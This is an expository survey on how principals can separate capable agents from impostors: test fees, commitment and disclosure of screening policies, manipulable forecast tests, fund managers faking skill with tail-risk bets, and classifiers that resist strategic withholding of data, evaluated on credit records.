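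Cheaper tests do not necessarily save capable agents money. Zhang and colleagues show that for some pairs of clearly different types, the capable type needs at least 1/(2c) tests on average under every perfectly accurate policy. These agents therefore spend on average at least half the value of acceptance on tests, whether each test costs a tenth of that value or a thousandth.

### What the fee assumes about agents

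The fee works so well because agents know their own types before the first test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if nobody knew, the principal would still need on the order of 1/ε² tests. Partial knowledge also weakens the fee. Suppose the fee is 0.55 and every agent thinks he is 60% likely to be capable, and so expects to pass 56% of the time. He takes a first test, and if he fails, he still thinks a second is just worth the fee. After two failures he is too doubtful to continue. The principal then accepts 84% of the capable agents and 75% of the impostors, so the fee does little to separate them. An impostor who is convinced that he is capable and never revises that belief will keep paying until he is accepted.

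Applicants who don't know their own quality may rely on published statistics. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* analyses a firm that screens candidates with a classifier, then gives a costly but accurate test to those who pass. For each group, the firm publishes the share of candidates passing the screening who are qualified. A candidate applies if her group's share is at least the cost of the test as a fraction of the job's value. Everyone in a group sees the same figure, so either they all apply or none do, and the decision to apply does not separate the qualified from the unqualified. The firm's choice of classifier affects these figures, and under mild conditions the firm can use that choice to decide which groups apply.

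The assumption that both types value acceptance equally matters as much as the assumption that they know their own type. If acceptance is worth v to the impostor and 1 to the capable type, a policy that asks for a single result can separate them only if v is below r. With pass rates of 60% and 50%, r is 1.2, so no such policy works if the impostor values acceptance 20% more than the capable type does. The two-test policy fails once the impostor values it about 7% more. When r is 100, as with the landmark discoveries, the impostor would have to value acceptance 100 times as much to make every single-result policy fail.

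Differences in wealth have the same effect, because an impostor to whom money matters half as much behaves like one who values acceptance twice as much. The model also sets no limit on what agents can spend. At a fee of 0.5, 40% of capable agents fail the first test and 16% fail the first two. Those 16% have already paid as much as acceptance is worth, and their best choice in the model is to pay again. If capable agents can afford only two tests, the principal loses 16% of them, and it loses everyone who cannot afford a single test.

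### Paying to change a score

In strategic classification, agents pay to change their features rather than to make another attempt. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2016 paper by Hardt and co-authors as perhaps the most influential work in the field. That paper gave the first efficient algorithms for learning a nearly optimal classifier when agents respond to it, under certain assumptions about costs.

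Suppose a university wants applicants whose true score is at least 190, and each point an applicant adds to her score costs 1% of what a place is worth. Nobody will pay for more than 100 points, so if scores have no upper limit, the university can set its threshold at 290. An applicant with a true score of 190 can just afford to reach it and one with 189 can't, so the university makes the right decision about everyone. But qualified applicants bear the cost of this accuracy, and one with a true score of 200 has to spend 90% of the value of her place to inflate her score to 290.

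In the fee model, by contrast, the agent pays for another genuine result, and how many it needs depends on luck. But both models rely on Spence's condition that capable agents must be able to gain acceptance for less. If unqualified applicants could raise their scores at half the price, the threshold of 290 would admit everyone with a score of 90 or more.

### When the principal needs to commit

Agents decide what to do by predicting how the principal will respond, so a policy can induce them to behave well even if the principal would prefer to abandon it once they have done so. With a fee of 0.55, for example, only capable agents take the test. If an agent fails the first test, the principal still knows the agent is capable and has no reason to require another. But if agents expected to be accepted after one failure, impostors would apply too, because they could get a place worth 1 for a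 single fee of 0.55. The principal therefore has to commit to testing agents it already knows are capable.

When evidence is free, a listener often gains nothing by committing to a rule in advance. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) analyses a speaker who makes one statement from a list that depends on the truth, and a listener who accepts or rejects. In one example, a television producer wants a guest with strong political views of any kind. The candidate may be a hawk (20% probability), a dove (20%), a pretender who can talk like either (30%), or an ignoramus who can only stay silent (30%). The best rule is to invite anyone who expresses a view, which goes wrong only with the pretender.

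Whether the producer would follow this rule if she were free to change her mind depends on how pretenders divide between the two poses. If every pretender posed as a dove, a dovish statement would come from a pretender with probability 30% and from a real dove with probability 20%, so she would rather refuse. If pretenders choose each pose half the time, the probabilities are 15% and 20%, and she would rather issue the invitation. Pretenders do equally well with either pose, so they have no reason to depart from an even split. The rule holds as long as neither pose attracts more than two-thirds of the pretenders, although Glazer and Rubinstein call the even split a knife-edge condition.

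They prove that the same is true of every problem of this kind with finitely many possible states. The listener would be willing to follow any rule that minimizes her errors, even without commitment, provided that speakers with several equally good statements choose among them in the right proportions. To prove this, they try to spread the impostors over the accepted statements so that no statement attracts more impostors than genuine speakers. If this is impossible, some set of accepted statements attracts more impostors than genuine speakers in total. The listener would then do better by refusing the whole set, so the rule cannot have been optimal.

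The result covers rules that look arbitrary. Suppose five facts are each equally likely to support the speaker or not, and the listener wants to accept if at least three do, but the speaker can show only two. If she accepts any two supporting facts, she is wrong 31% of the time. If she divides the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and accepts only two supporting facts from the same group, she is wrong 12.5% of the time, and no rule does better. A speaker with three supporting facts always has two in the same group, so one who shows a supporting fact from each group must have only two. The listener would want to refuse him even if she had not promised to follow the rule.

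The chair who reads one paper out of 50 also fits this model if papers fall into finitely many kinds, she knows how common each type of candidate is, and she wants to minimize the expected loss from errors. In that case, she does not need to commit to her best policy.

Commitment can matter again when there are more than two outcomes. In Glazer and Rubinstein's counterexample, recast here as a hiring decision, 40% of candidates deserve a permanent post and 60% deserve a fixed-term one. All candidates prefer the permanent post to the fixed-term one, and either post to rejection. Those who deserve a fixed-term post can prove it or keep quiet, while the others can't prove anything. A correct appointment is worth 1 to the university, a wrong one −1 and a rejection 0.

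The university's best fixed rule, worth 0.6, is to give fixed-term posts to candidates who offer proof and reject those who don't. If the university can change its mind, it will realize that the silent candidates deserve permanent posts. The others will then keep quiet too, and the university can expect no more than 0.2.

The university in this example would rather reject a candidate who deserves a permanent post than give her a fixed-term one, which is an odd preference. If it ranked rejection last for her, its best rule could be to offer everyone a fixed-term post, and it could do that without commitment. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) studies a principal who chooses from a range of rewards and wants the reward to fit the agent. The agent always wants as much as possible and chooses which evidence to disclose. Under conditions on the evidence and on the prominence of truth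 that Hart, Kremer and Perry regard as natural, the outcome is the same whether or not the principal commits.

### Telling applicants part of the policy

A principal can commit to a policy without publishing it. In the cost-free model, the principal has little reason to keep the policy secret, because the guarantee already holds against impostors who know it, and capable agents need to know it to choose the right signals. When agents pay to change their scores, uncertainty about the policy might discourage some of them from paying.

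Cohen and colleagues consider a principal who has chosen a classifier and can truthfully rule out some alternatives without naming the one it uses. In one of their examples, rescaled here, applicants to a university have true scores uniformly distributed from 0 to 200, and those with at least 190 are qualified. Each added point costs 1% of what a place is worth, so applicants will add up to 100 points to get in. The university would need a threshold of 290 to admit only qualified applicants, but nobody can score above 200. If it publishes a threshold of 200, everyone with a true score of at least 100 reaches it, and the university decides correctly only 55% of the time.

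Now suppose applicants know only that the threshold is either 180 or 200, and think there is a 90% chance that it is 180. Getting from 180 to 200 would raise an applicant's chance of acceptance by ten percentage points, so it is worth at most ten points of effort. Only applicants who already have at least 190 will go on to 200. The others stop at 180 or stay where they are. The real threshold is 200, so the university correctly accepts the first group and rejects everyone else.

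In this example the university could achieve the same result by saying nothing, because applicants already believed that the threshold was one of these two. Partial release can also beat both silence and full publication. For example, suppose applicants initially think there is a 50% chance that the threshold is 100, a 45% chance that it is 180 and a 5% chance that it is 200.

| What the university tells applicants | Who raises their score to 200 | Correct decisions |
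|---|---|---|
| The threshold is 200 | Everyone with at least 100 | 55% |
| Nothing | Those with at least 195 | 97.5% |
| The threshold is not 100 | Those with at least 190 | 100% |

If the university says nothing, applicants with scores from 190 to 195 think they are safe enough, and the university wrongly rejects them. Ruling out 100 gives them a reason to make the last effort but doesn't persuade the unqualified to do so. Only 5% of applicants are qualified, so rejecting everyone would be right 95% of the time. The 55% figure therefore makes publication look worse than it would in a more balanced population.

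Cohen and colleagues show that working out what to reveal is NP-hard when applicants may hold any beliefs about the threshold, but that there is an efficient method when applicants think every threshold on a list is equally likely. They credit Ghalme and co-authors (2021) with the first proof that a principal in strategic classification may make fewer errors by publishing its classifier than by hiding it.

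### Hiding a policy that changes

Secrecy is more harmful when the principal is still learning which policy to use. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study agents who arrive one at a time. A *manipulation graph*, like the list of permitted conversions, specifies how each agent can change his features. After each decision, the principal finds out whether the agent was qualified, and it can revise its classifier.

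If the principal hides the current classifier, agents respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones. The weights, starting from the most recent, are 1, γ, γ² and so on, with γ between 0 and 1. In the worst case, hiding the classifier multiplies the number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), or by the graph's maximum in-degree, which is the largest number of different feature sets that agents can make look the same.

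The factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from agents' memories. Suppose applicants from one school can submit either a portfolio or an essay. The university has long accepted their portfolios, but discovers that it should accept their essays instead. It can't accept both, because unqualified applicants can produce portfolios. If it publishes the change, the next qualified applicant sends an essay. If it doesn't, qualified applicants keep sending portfolios until the new rule outweighs the old one in their memories. The university wrongly rejects all of these applicants, 7 of them when γ is 0.9 and 69 when γ is 0.99.

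The in-degree matters because secrecy makes mistakes less informative. Suppose only one of three specialties is useful to a university, but the university doesn't know which one, and applicants with any of the three can submit the same general CV instead of a specialist one. If the university announces that it will reject all three specialties, applicants gain nothing by changing their CVs, so they submit their specialist ones. When the university learns that it has rejected a qualified applicant, it can see which specialty she had. If it keeps the rule secret, all the applicants may send the general CV, hoping it helps. The university then learns that it made a mistake but not which specialty to accept, and it may have to make many more mistakes to find out.

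Shao and colleagues find the same factor when the classifier is public but agents who cannot win change their features anyway. The damage therefore comes from pointless changes, which secrecy encourages but does not always cause. Their lower bounds assume the worst possible sequence of agents and cover only principals who learn by deterministic rules, so an ordinary university could do considerably better.

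These findings are consistent with the advantage of partial release because the two models differ in what publication can achieve. Shao and colleagues assume that some classifier would make no mistakes if agents knew it and responded to it, so a principal who publishes that classifier cannot do better through secrecy. In the example with scores, the best published threshold is wrong 45% of the time, so secrecy could reduce errors substantially.

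Unqualified applicants in that example stop at 180 because they think the extra chance isn't worth the cost of the remaining 20 points. Shao and colleagues' graph limits which changes agents can make but attaches no cost to them, so impostors never give up because of false beliefs. The only effect of false beliefs there is that qualified agents move to the wrong place.

The advantage of partial release also depends on applicants being badly wrong. They must think a threshold of 180 is nine times as likely as the true threshold of 200. Cohen and colleagues do not require these beliefs to match experience. A university that used the same threshold every year would reject everyone who stopped at 180, and later applicants would probably hear about it. Once they were sure the threshold was 200, everyone with at least 100 points would pay to reach it, and the university would be back to 55% whether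 or not it had published anything.

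## Theory on impostors who can pass a long record of tests

In the 2019 model, any positive margin lets the principal separate capable agents from impostors if the record is long enough. Economists have studied two professions in which even a long record can fail to separate them. A weather forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a very broad class of tests, and a fund manager with no skill can produce years of good returns by taking a small risk of losing everything.

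### Forecasting without knowledge

Suppose a principal wants to know whether a forecaster knows the true chances of rain. Each day she sees his forecast and then the weather. She learns little from one day, because it can rain after a correct forecast of 25%. She might instead check whether his average forecast is close to the share of days on which it rained.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a rule that lets a forecaster pass this check whatever the weather. On the first day he forecasts a 50% chance of rain. Each day after that, he forecasts 100% if his forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0% if they add up to more. The two totals always differ by one half, so after 100 days his average forecast is half a percentage point from the actual share of rainy days.

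A stricter and more popular test is *calibration*, which requires rain on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and likewise for every other forecast. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, show that a forecaster can pass this test with uninformative forecasts. If dry and wet days alternate, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who says 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet day is much more useful but fails the test.

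No fixed rule is sure to pass the calibration test, because it might rain whenever the rule puts the chance of rain below 50% and stay dry otherwise. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who chooses his forecasts partly at random can be almost certain to be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather.

The principal could add finer checks, but this doesn't solve the problem. If the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry days, a constant forecast of a 50% chance of rain passes separate checks on odd and even days but fails a check on days that follow two dry ones. However, Foster and Vohra report that Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can eventually pass every such check that a computer could carry out, all at the same time.

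### Sandroni's argument

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that the weakness is not specific to calibration. Suppose the principal decides after a fixed number of days, and a forecaster who knows the true process passes with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever that process is. Then an ignorant forecaster can also pass with probability at least 1 − δ on every sequence of weather. The argument runs as follows:

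1. Treat the test as a game. The forecaster chooses a way of forecasting, an imaginary opponent chooses the weather, and the forecaster wins if he passes. Both may choose at random.
2. Suppose the opponent has to reveal its plan first. Even a random plan is just a probability distribution over sequences of weather, so it is one of the processes that might be true.
3. The forecaster can work out the chance of rain that this plan implies for each day, and announce it. He is then a forecaster who knows the true process, so he passes with probability at least 1 − δ.
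4. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves makes no difference in a game like this. If the forecaster can secure 1 − δ by moving second, some random way of forecasting secures 1 − δ when he moves first. (Sandroni uses Fan's version of the theorem, and the fixed deadline ensures that it applies.)
5. That way of forecasting works against every plan the opponent could have chosen, including each single sequence of weather.

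The forecaster needs to know the test but nothing about the weather. His remaining risk of failure comes from his own random choices.

The theorem guarantees an ignorant forecaster only the lowest pass rate an expert could have, which may be well below the expert's actual rate. Suppose a test lasts one day and the forecaster passes if the outcome he called more likely occurs. A forecast of exactly 50% counts as a forecast of no rain. An expert passes at least half the time, so δ is 0.5. An ignorant forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between forecasting 40% and 60% also passes half the time, whether or not it rains. But if the true chance of rain is 90%, the expert passes 90% of the time and the ignorant forecaster still passes only 50% of the time.

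Impostors can pass when principals want δ to be small for every process, including weather as unpredictable as a coin toss. With δ at 5%, a one-day test can fail a forecaster only if he gave a probability of 5% or less to what happened, so anyone who says 50% passes.

### More data, heavier penalties and secret tests

Olszewski and Sandroni remove the deadline, so their principal can collect data for as long as she likes and reject the forecaster at any time. She may use only the weather so far and the forecasts he has made for it. An ignorant forecaster can still pass with a probability as close to 1 − δ as he likes. Shmaya extends the result to every test of day-by-day forecasts that satisfies a mild mathematical condition, including tests that reach a verdict only after infinitely many days.

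Penalties don't keep the ignorant forecaster out either. Suppose a forecaster receives a reward for taking part but pays 100 if he fails, and an expert's risk of failure may be as high as 5%. To be sure of attracting experts, the principal must offer at least 5. Any reward slightly above 5 also attracts an ignorant forecaster, even one who judges the contract by its worst case, because he can hold his own risk to just over 5%. In the self-selection model, a fee for each test could deter impostors because they needed more attempts than capable agents did, but the ignorant forecaster doesn't have that disadvantage.

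Choosing the test at random doesn't help if the forecaster knows the odds, since a random mixture of tests is itself a test. If he doesn't know the odds, his task is harder because, as Olszewski and Sandroni show, no single way of forecasting protects him against every test the principal might use.

These results are consistent with the separation theorem because they drop its assumption that the principal knows the capable type's distribution g. The expert here might be describing any process, and the principal has promised to pass him in every case, so she has no particular set of signals to count. The forecaster can also announce any probability, whatever he knows. In the terms of the 2019 model, any sample can become any signal, and the principal's only protection is that the forecaster can't choose the weather.

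### Asking for more, or promising less

A principal could demand the forecaster's whole theory at the start, including predictions such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after". She could then test him on what he would have predicted if the weather had been different. Olszewski and Sandroni's *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs a test of this kind that passes the true theory with probability 1 and that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. Many real forecasters could not submit such a theory, because they learn the chance of rain on a given day only shortly beforehand.

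She could also rule out some processes in advance. Suppose she knows that the chance of rain is the same every day, and asks the forecaster to name it before she collects any data. She fails him if the share of rainy days over 738 days differs from his number by more than 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, a forecaster who knows the chance passes at least 95% of the time. One who doesn't know it has to guess. There are ten possible shares of rainy days spaced more than 0.1 apart, and any number he names is within 0.05 of at most one of them. So for at least one of those shares, he passes no more than 10% of the time, however he randomises.

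Sandroni's argument fails here at the third step. Suppose the opponent tosses a coin at the start to set the daily chance of rain at either 30% or 70%. A forecaster who knows about the coin toss but not its result cannot name a single number that passes more than about half the time. The mixture of the two processes does not have a constant, independent chance of rain, so the principal never promised to pass a forecaster who describes the mixture.

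Restrictions that allow such mixtures may not stop impostors from passing. Olszewski and Sandroni find that an ignorant forecaster can still pass if the principal knows only that the daily chance of rain lies between two limits. Their proof fails if the chance always lies outside some middle range, such as 40% to 60%.

More realistic restrictions also work. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) requires the expert's theory to be one that can eventually be learned from data, as the standard processes in statistics can. The expert names a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies, and the principal tests that prediction. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs a test for day-by-day forecasts of processes in which the order of wet and dry days carries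 no information.

Under any restriction, the principal will reject a correct forecaster if she has ruled out the true process by mistake. A strong restriction may also make the forecaster unnecessary. If the chance of rain is constant, for example, she can estimate it herself after 738 days of weather. The test can still show that he knew the chance at the start, but this is useful only if she wants to hire him for something else.

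Stewart, an economist at the University of Toronto, instead weakens the guarantee that experts will pass. In his model, the principal has beliefs about which processes are likely, and the test may fail an expert as long as the probability of this is small under those beliefs. Effective tests then generally exist, but experts can no longer count on passing when the truth is something the principal thought very improbable.

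### Setting forecasters against each other

Principals often have several forecasters to choose from and may only need to know which is best. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, prove that if one of two experts knows the true process, a simple test can identify that expert as accurately as desired within a fixed time. The principal doesn't need prior knowledge of the process or forecasts for situations that never arose.

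The principal can use the likelihood ratio here too, comparing the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to the actual weather. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%, the expert says 70% and his rival says 50%. A wet day multiplies the ratio of the expert's probability to his rival's by 1.4, and a dry day multiplies it by 0.6. After about 37 days, the ratio will typically reach 20. An ignorant forecaster has at most a 5% chance of ever getting ahead of the true probabilities by a factor of 20.

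A rival makes this difference because he knows more than just the opponent's plan. If a coin toss at the start sets the chance of rain at 30% or 70%, a lone forecaster who announces the average of the two possibilities, updated each day, counts as an expert on the process as a whole, but he looks ignorant next to a rival who knows how the coin landed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein make the general point that a lottery over processes is equivalent to a single process when there is one expert, but not when a second expert knows the lottery's result.

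*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) uses a version of calibration that checks each forecaster separately on the days when the others made a given forecast. On days when one forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and another gives 50%, the share of days with rain can match at most one of them. A true expert passes whatever his rivals do, and false experts fail except in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense.

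The main conclusions of both results require a true expert among the candidates. Foster and Vohra cite a 2009 theorem of Olszewski and Sandroni on tests that pick out a forecaster who knows the truth. If none of the forecasters knows it, each can produce false forecasts that pass, without coordinating with the others. A forecaster who knows his rival's method and the rule of comparison also faces a known test again. Even so, comparing forecasters fits practice better than judging one alone. *On comparison of expert* (2017) notes that people often face conflicting experts in weather, finance and medicine, yet finds only these two papers on how to design a test that compares them.

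### Making the impostor's calculation too hard

Sandroni proves that a successful way of forecasting exists, but the forecaster may be unable to compute it. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, construct a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only if he can solve computational problems believed to be extremely hard.

A 2006 version by Fortnow and Vohra includes an example based on factoring. The principal reads the sequence of wet and dry days as a code, in which the first part gives a large number and the rest may give its prime factors. She fails the forecaster only if the correct factors appear and he had assigned them a probability below δ, given the number. An expert fails only when an event with a true probability below δ occurs, so his risk of failure is less than δ.

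An ignorant forecaster must be able to pass even when the weather encodes the factors of any given number. To pass, he must give the right factors a probability of at least δ. Anyone could then find the factors in about 1/δ attempts by drawing random sequences from his forecasts. Many encryption systems depend on the belief that no fast method can factor large numbers.

The example of weather that prints factorizations is artificial. It proves that some quick tests are very hard to cheat, but it doesn't make ordinary tests any harder to cheat. An impostor can still pass the check on average forecasts by using a rule that anyone could follow with pencil and paper.

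### One prediction at the right time

Another approach is to give up the guarantee that experts pass, and choose the test that best separates experts from impostors on average. Deb, Pai and Said (2018), in *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, analyse a politician who wants to hire an election forecaster before her own campaign and can watch applicants during an earlier one. In the basic model, a forecaster receives a series of private polls, each pointing to one of two possible winners. A good forecaster's polls are right more often than a poor one's. The forecaster reports after each poll, and after the election the politician decides whether to hire him.

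If she could see the polls, she would use both their accuracy and their consistency, because a good forecaster's polls agree with each other more often. But when the forecaster writes the reports himself, consistency is worthless as evidence, since anyone can name the same winner every week. Deb and colleagues prove that her best policy without a lottery is to pick one date, ask for one prediction, and hire the forecaster if it comes true. Both types of forecaster then do best by naming the winner they think more likely.

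The date matters because poor forecasters eventually predict almost as well as good ones. Suppose a good forecaster's polls are right 80% of the time and a poor one's 60%, and the candidate voters prefer always wins. Each forecaster predicts a win for the candidate who leads in most of his polls.

| Polls before the prediction | Good forecaster right | Poor forecaster right | Difference in percentage points |
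|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| 3 | 90% | 65% | 25 |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 26 |
| 9 | 98% | 73% | 25 |
| 25 | almost 100% | 85% | 15 |
| 101 | almost 100% | 98% | 2 |

The politician's best policy is to ask after five polls and ignore everything that comes later, but she still hires 68% of the poor forecasters.

If she could see the polls themselves, their accuracy would give her a margin of 0.2, and the two-type formula would require 150 of them. The 2019 guarantee doesn't apply to reported polls because a forecaster can turn any poll into either report, which makes the directed distance between the two types' reports zero. The only thing he can't control is the single election result. The guarantee would apply again, with a margin of 0.26, if he made one prediction in each of many independent elections. The formula would then require about 90 elections, which would take about 360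 years if they were American presidential elections.

The politician gains nothing from committing to this policy in advance, since Deb and colleagues find an equilibrium with the same result when she is free to change her mind. They also show that a policy based on one well-timed prediction remains the best for much more general kinds of information, as long as the public event has only two outcomes. If she is willing to hire by lottery and the campaign is long enough, she can do somewhat better.

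### Buying a good record

Fund managers' returns look much harder to fake than forecasts, because investors can count the money. Suppose the benchmark, the standard portfolio against which investors judge a fund, earns nothing. Each year, a manager with no skill puts the whole fund on a bet that gains 10% with probability 1/1.1, about 91%, and otherwise loses everything, so the average return is zero. About 62% of such managers will show 10% returns for five years in a row, and about 39% will do so for ten.

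If 1,000 of these managers started alongside 100 skilled managers who really earned 10% every year, about 386 of the 486 perfect ten-year records would belong to managers with no skill. Options and other derivatives make such bets easy to arrange. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* remarks that strategies with very rare but very large losses seem especially well suited to disguising luck as skill.

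An unskilled manager can also imitate a record that includes bad years. Suppose a skilled manager gains 20% in four years out of five and loses 10% in the other, for an average gain of 14%. Each year the unskilled manager can draw one of these two results at random, in the same proportions, then arrange a bet that produces it with probability 1/1.14 and loses everything otherwise. Until the year he is ruined, his record has the same distribution as the skilled manager's. An investor who sees only the funds that still exist can't tell the two apart, however long their records are. Firms can create the same problem on purpose by opening to the public only those trial funds that did well.

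In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) use this kind of mimicry to show that unskilled managers can exploit any fee structure that doesn't penalize poor performance. If a fund of 100 million pays its manager 20% of profits, a skilled manager with steady returns of 10% earns 2 million in the first year, and his imitator can expect 1.8 million. If investors instead pay the whole fee after ten years, the skilled manager earns 31.9 million and the imitator can expect 12.3 million. The delay reduces the imitator's expected fee from 91% to 39% of the skilled manager's, but imitation is still profitable.

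According to Foster and Young's *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010), this coat-tail effect remains substantial even when investors postpone payment, reclaim bonuses after later losses, or impose outright penalties. They conclude that no payment method can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones using returns alone.

In the example, a fully symmetric fee comes close to keeping the imitator out. If the manager also had to pay 20% of any loss, the imitator would gain 2 million with probability 10/11 and lose 20 million with probability 1/11, so he would break even on average. That wouldn't deter him, and he would profit if he could escape part of the penalty, for example through bankruptcy. Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund has a similar weakness. In a 2008 version of the earlier paper, Young and Foster conclude that neither stakes nor penalties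 can fully correct the problem, because of the nature of the derivatives market. Presumably a manager could use derivatives to offset his own stake.

### What would expose an unskilled manager

The most direct remedy is for investors to look at what the manager holds. Foster and Young make an exception for investors with specific knowledge of the strategy, who could see that one bad year would ruin the fund. Skilled managers may be unwilling to allow this, since an investor who knows the strategy could copy it.

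Foster and Vohra explain that classic performance measures such as the Sharpe ratio, which compares average excess return with volatility, assume that returns follow a normal or similar distribution. Managers can use derivatives to violate that assumption and raise their scores. In 2007, Goetzmann and co-authors proposed a measure that an uninformed manager can't improve by departing from the benchmark. But a measure calculated from past returns can't reflect a loss that hasn't happened yet, so the 39% of imitators with ten perfect years would get the same score as the skilled manager with steady returns.

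Another test works against any system of fair bets. If a manager has no skill, the value of his fund relative to the benchmark is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected future value always equals its present value. Whatever bets he places, the chance that this relative value ever reaches 20 times its starting level is at most 1 in 20. An investor who waits for a twentyfold gain relative to the benchmark therefore accepts at most 5% of unskilled managers. A skilled manager who beats the benchmark by 10% a year needs 32 years to pass.

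The separation theorem gives the same figure for the all-or-nothing bet. The manager with steady returns is never ruined, so an investor who could see every fund, including the failed ones, would reject any that had collapsed. After 32 years, fewer than 5% of the imitators would be left.

However, the theorem assumes that the impostor draws his results from a fixed distribution b and that the principal decides only once the record is complete. A fund manager can choose his distribution from all the fair bets on the market after seeing how investors will judge him, and he collects fees while they wait. He can also make ruin rarer by imitating a less impressive manager. If the skilled manager beats the benchmark by 2% a year, the imitator's annual risk of ruin is about 2%, and the skilled manager needs 152 years to achieve a twentyfold gain.

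## Classifiers tested on credit records with simulated withholding

The theorems about separating sets assume that the principal knows how often each type produces each kind of result. A lender or a college has to learn this from past records, many of which have gaps. Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, designed classifiers for this situation and tested them on credit records. In their model, an applicant can leave any of the fields in her record blank but cannot change their contents. The principal can't tell whether she hid a value or never had one.

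The task is difficult because some honest applicants also have gaps in their records. If every honest applicant had a complete record, the principal could reject anyone who left a field blank.

### Two test scores

Many American colleges accept either the SAT or the ACT as an admission test. Some applicants take both and report only the better score. In an example from Krishnaswamy and colleagues, each score is high or low, and the eight possible records are equally common.

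| SAT | ACT | Share qualified | Accept if everyone is honest | Accept under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| High | Low | 70% | Yes | Yes |
| High | Missing | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| Missing | High | 60% | Yes | No |
| Low | High | 30% | No | No |
| Low | Missing | 20% | No | No |
| Missing | Low | 20% | No | No |
| Low | Low | 10% | No | No |

With honest applicants, the college would accept the first four kinds of record and be wrong 25% of the time. But an applicant with a low SAT score and a high ACT score can leave out the SAT and look like someone who took only the ACT. The college therefore can't accept the record "SAT missing, ACT high" without also accepting "SAT low, ACT high". If it accepts both, it is wrong 30% of the time. The best it can do is reject both and be wrong 27.5% of the time.

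The best policy is to accept everyone with a high SAT score and ignore the ACT. It rejects applicants who took only the ACT and did well, though 60% of them are qualified.

### Three classifiers that remove the reason to hide

Hiding one field and then another is the same as hiding both at once, so the revelation principle holds and the principal needs to consider only truthful classifiers. Krishnaswamy and colleagues propose three such classifiers.

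MINCUT uses the minimum-cut method to find the truthful rule with the fewest errors on the training records. If those records represented the whole population exactly, no classifier could do better. But MINCUT doesn't generalize to unfamiliar records. It accepts a new applicant only if her record, possibly with some fields hidden, matches an accepted training record.

The hill-climbing classifier combines several simpler ones and accepts an applicant if any of them does. Each simpler classifier uses a fixed set of fields and rejects anyone who lacks one of those fields. Filling in another field can only make an applicant eligible for more of these classifiers, so hiding a field never helps. Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that every truthful classifier has this form. To train theirs, they refit each simpler classifier in turn to the records that all the others reject, until the total number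 of errors stops falling. There are 2ᵏ possible sets of k fields, so in practice they use only a few.

The third method modifies logistic regression, which gives each field a weight, adds up the weighted values and accepts if the total is high enough. In the truthful version, every value is zero or more, a blank counts as zero and no weight can be negative, so filling in a field cannot lower the total. But without negative weights, the method has to ignore a field like "payments missed this year", where a high number is a bad sign. The principal can get around this by adding an inverted field, such as 12 minus the number of payments missed, or by dividing the values into ranges and giving each range its own weight.

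(The pseudocode in the paper also prevents the constant term from being negative, which would make the classifier accept everyone. The accuracies in the paper show that the experiments can't have used it in that form.)

### How the test worked

The records came from four public credit-approval datasets from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan. The smallest, from Australia, has 690 records with 15 fields, and the largest, from Taiwan, has 30,000 records with 23 fields. The Polish set has the most fields, 64. Krishnaswamy and colleagues discarded records at random until each set was half good risks and half bad, so that random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They then deleted 20% of all values at random to represent values missing for reasons other than deliberate withholding. They trained each classifier on half the records, tested it on the other half, and averaged the accuracy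 over 100 runs.

They calculated each accuracy twice. Under truthful reporting, the test applicants showed every value they had. Under strategic reporting, each applicant hid whichever fields would get her accepted, if any choice would.

Two standard ways of handling gaps were tested for comparison. *Imputation* fills a gap with the average or most common value. *Reduced-feature modelling* trains a separate classifier for each combination of available fields. The table gives the results for four selected fields. Every method except MINCUT is built on logistic regression. Where accuracy differed between truthful and strategic reporting, the table shows both numbers, in that order.

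| Method, four fields | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing | 79.2% | 63.9% | 65.9% | 64.8% |
| MINCUT | 77.0% | 58.0% | 50.1% | 65.2% |
| Truthful logistic regression | 78.8% | 65.4% | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| Imputation | 79.6% → 79.1% | 66.3% → 58.0% | 71.4% → 66.0% | 67.0% → 61.8% |
| Reduced-feature modelling | 80.8% → 54.5% | 63.1% → 50.8% | 67.0% → 51.1% | 66.5% → 59.0% |

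### Why the standard methods fail, and why they sometimes don't

Reduced-feature modelling is the most accurate method on the Australian data when applicants are honest, but it does little better than random guessing when they withhold fields strategically. By withholding fields, an applicant who has four can choose among the classifiers trained for each combination of them, and she needs only one to accept her. Some of these classifiers were trained on very few records, so one of them is often too lenient.

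The results for other amounts of missing data confirm that honest gaps create the opening:

| Share of values missing (Australia, four fields) | Reduced-feature modelling, truthful | Reduced-feature modelling, strategic | Hill-climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.1% | 86.1% | 85.9% |
| 10% | 82.7% | 54.3% | 81.4% |
| 20% | 80.8% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 30% | 78.8% | 58.4% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 77.1% | 63.1% | 75.1% |

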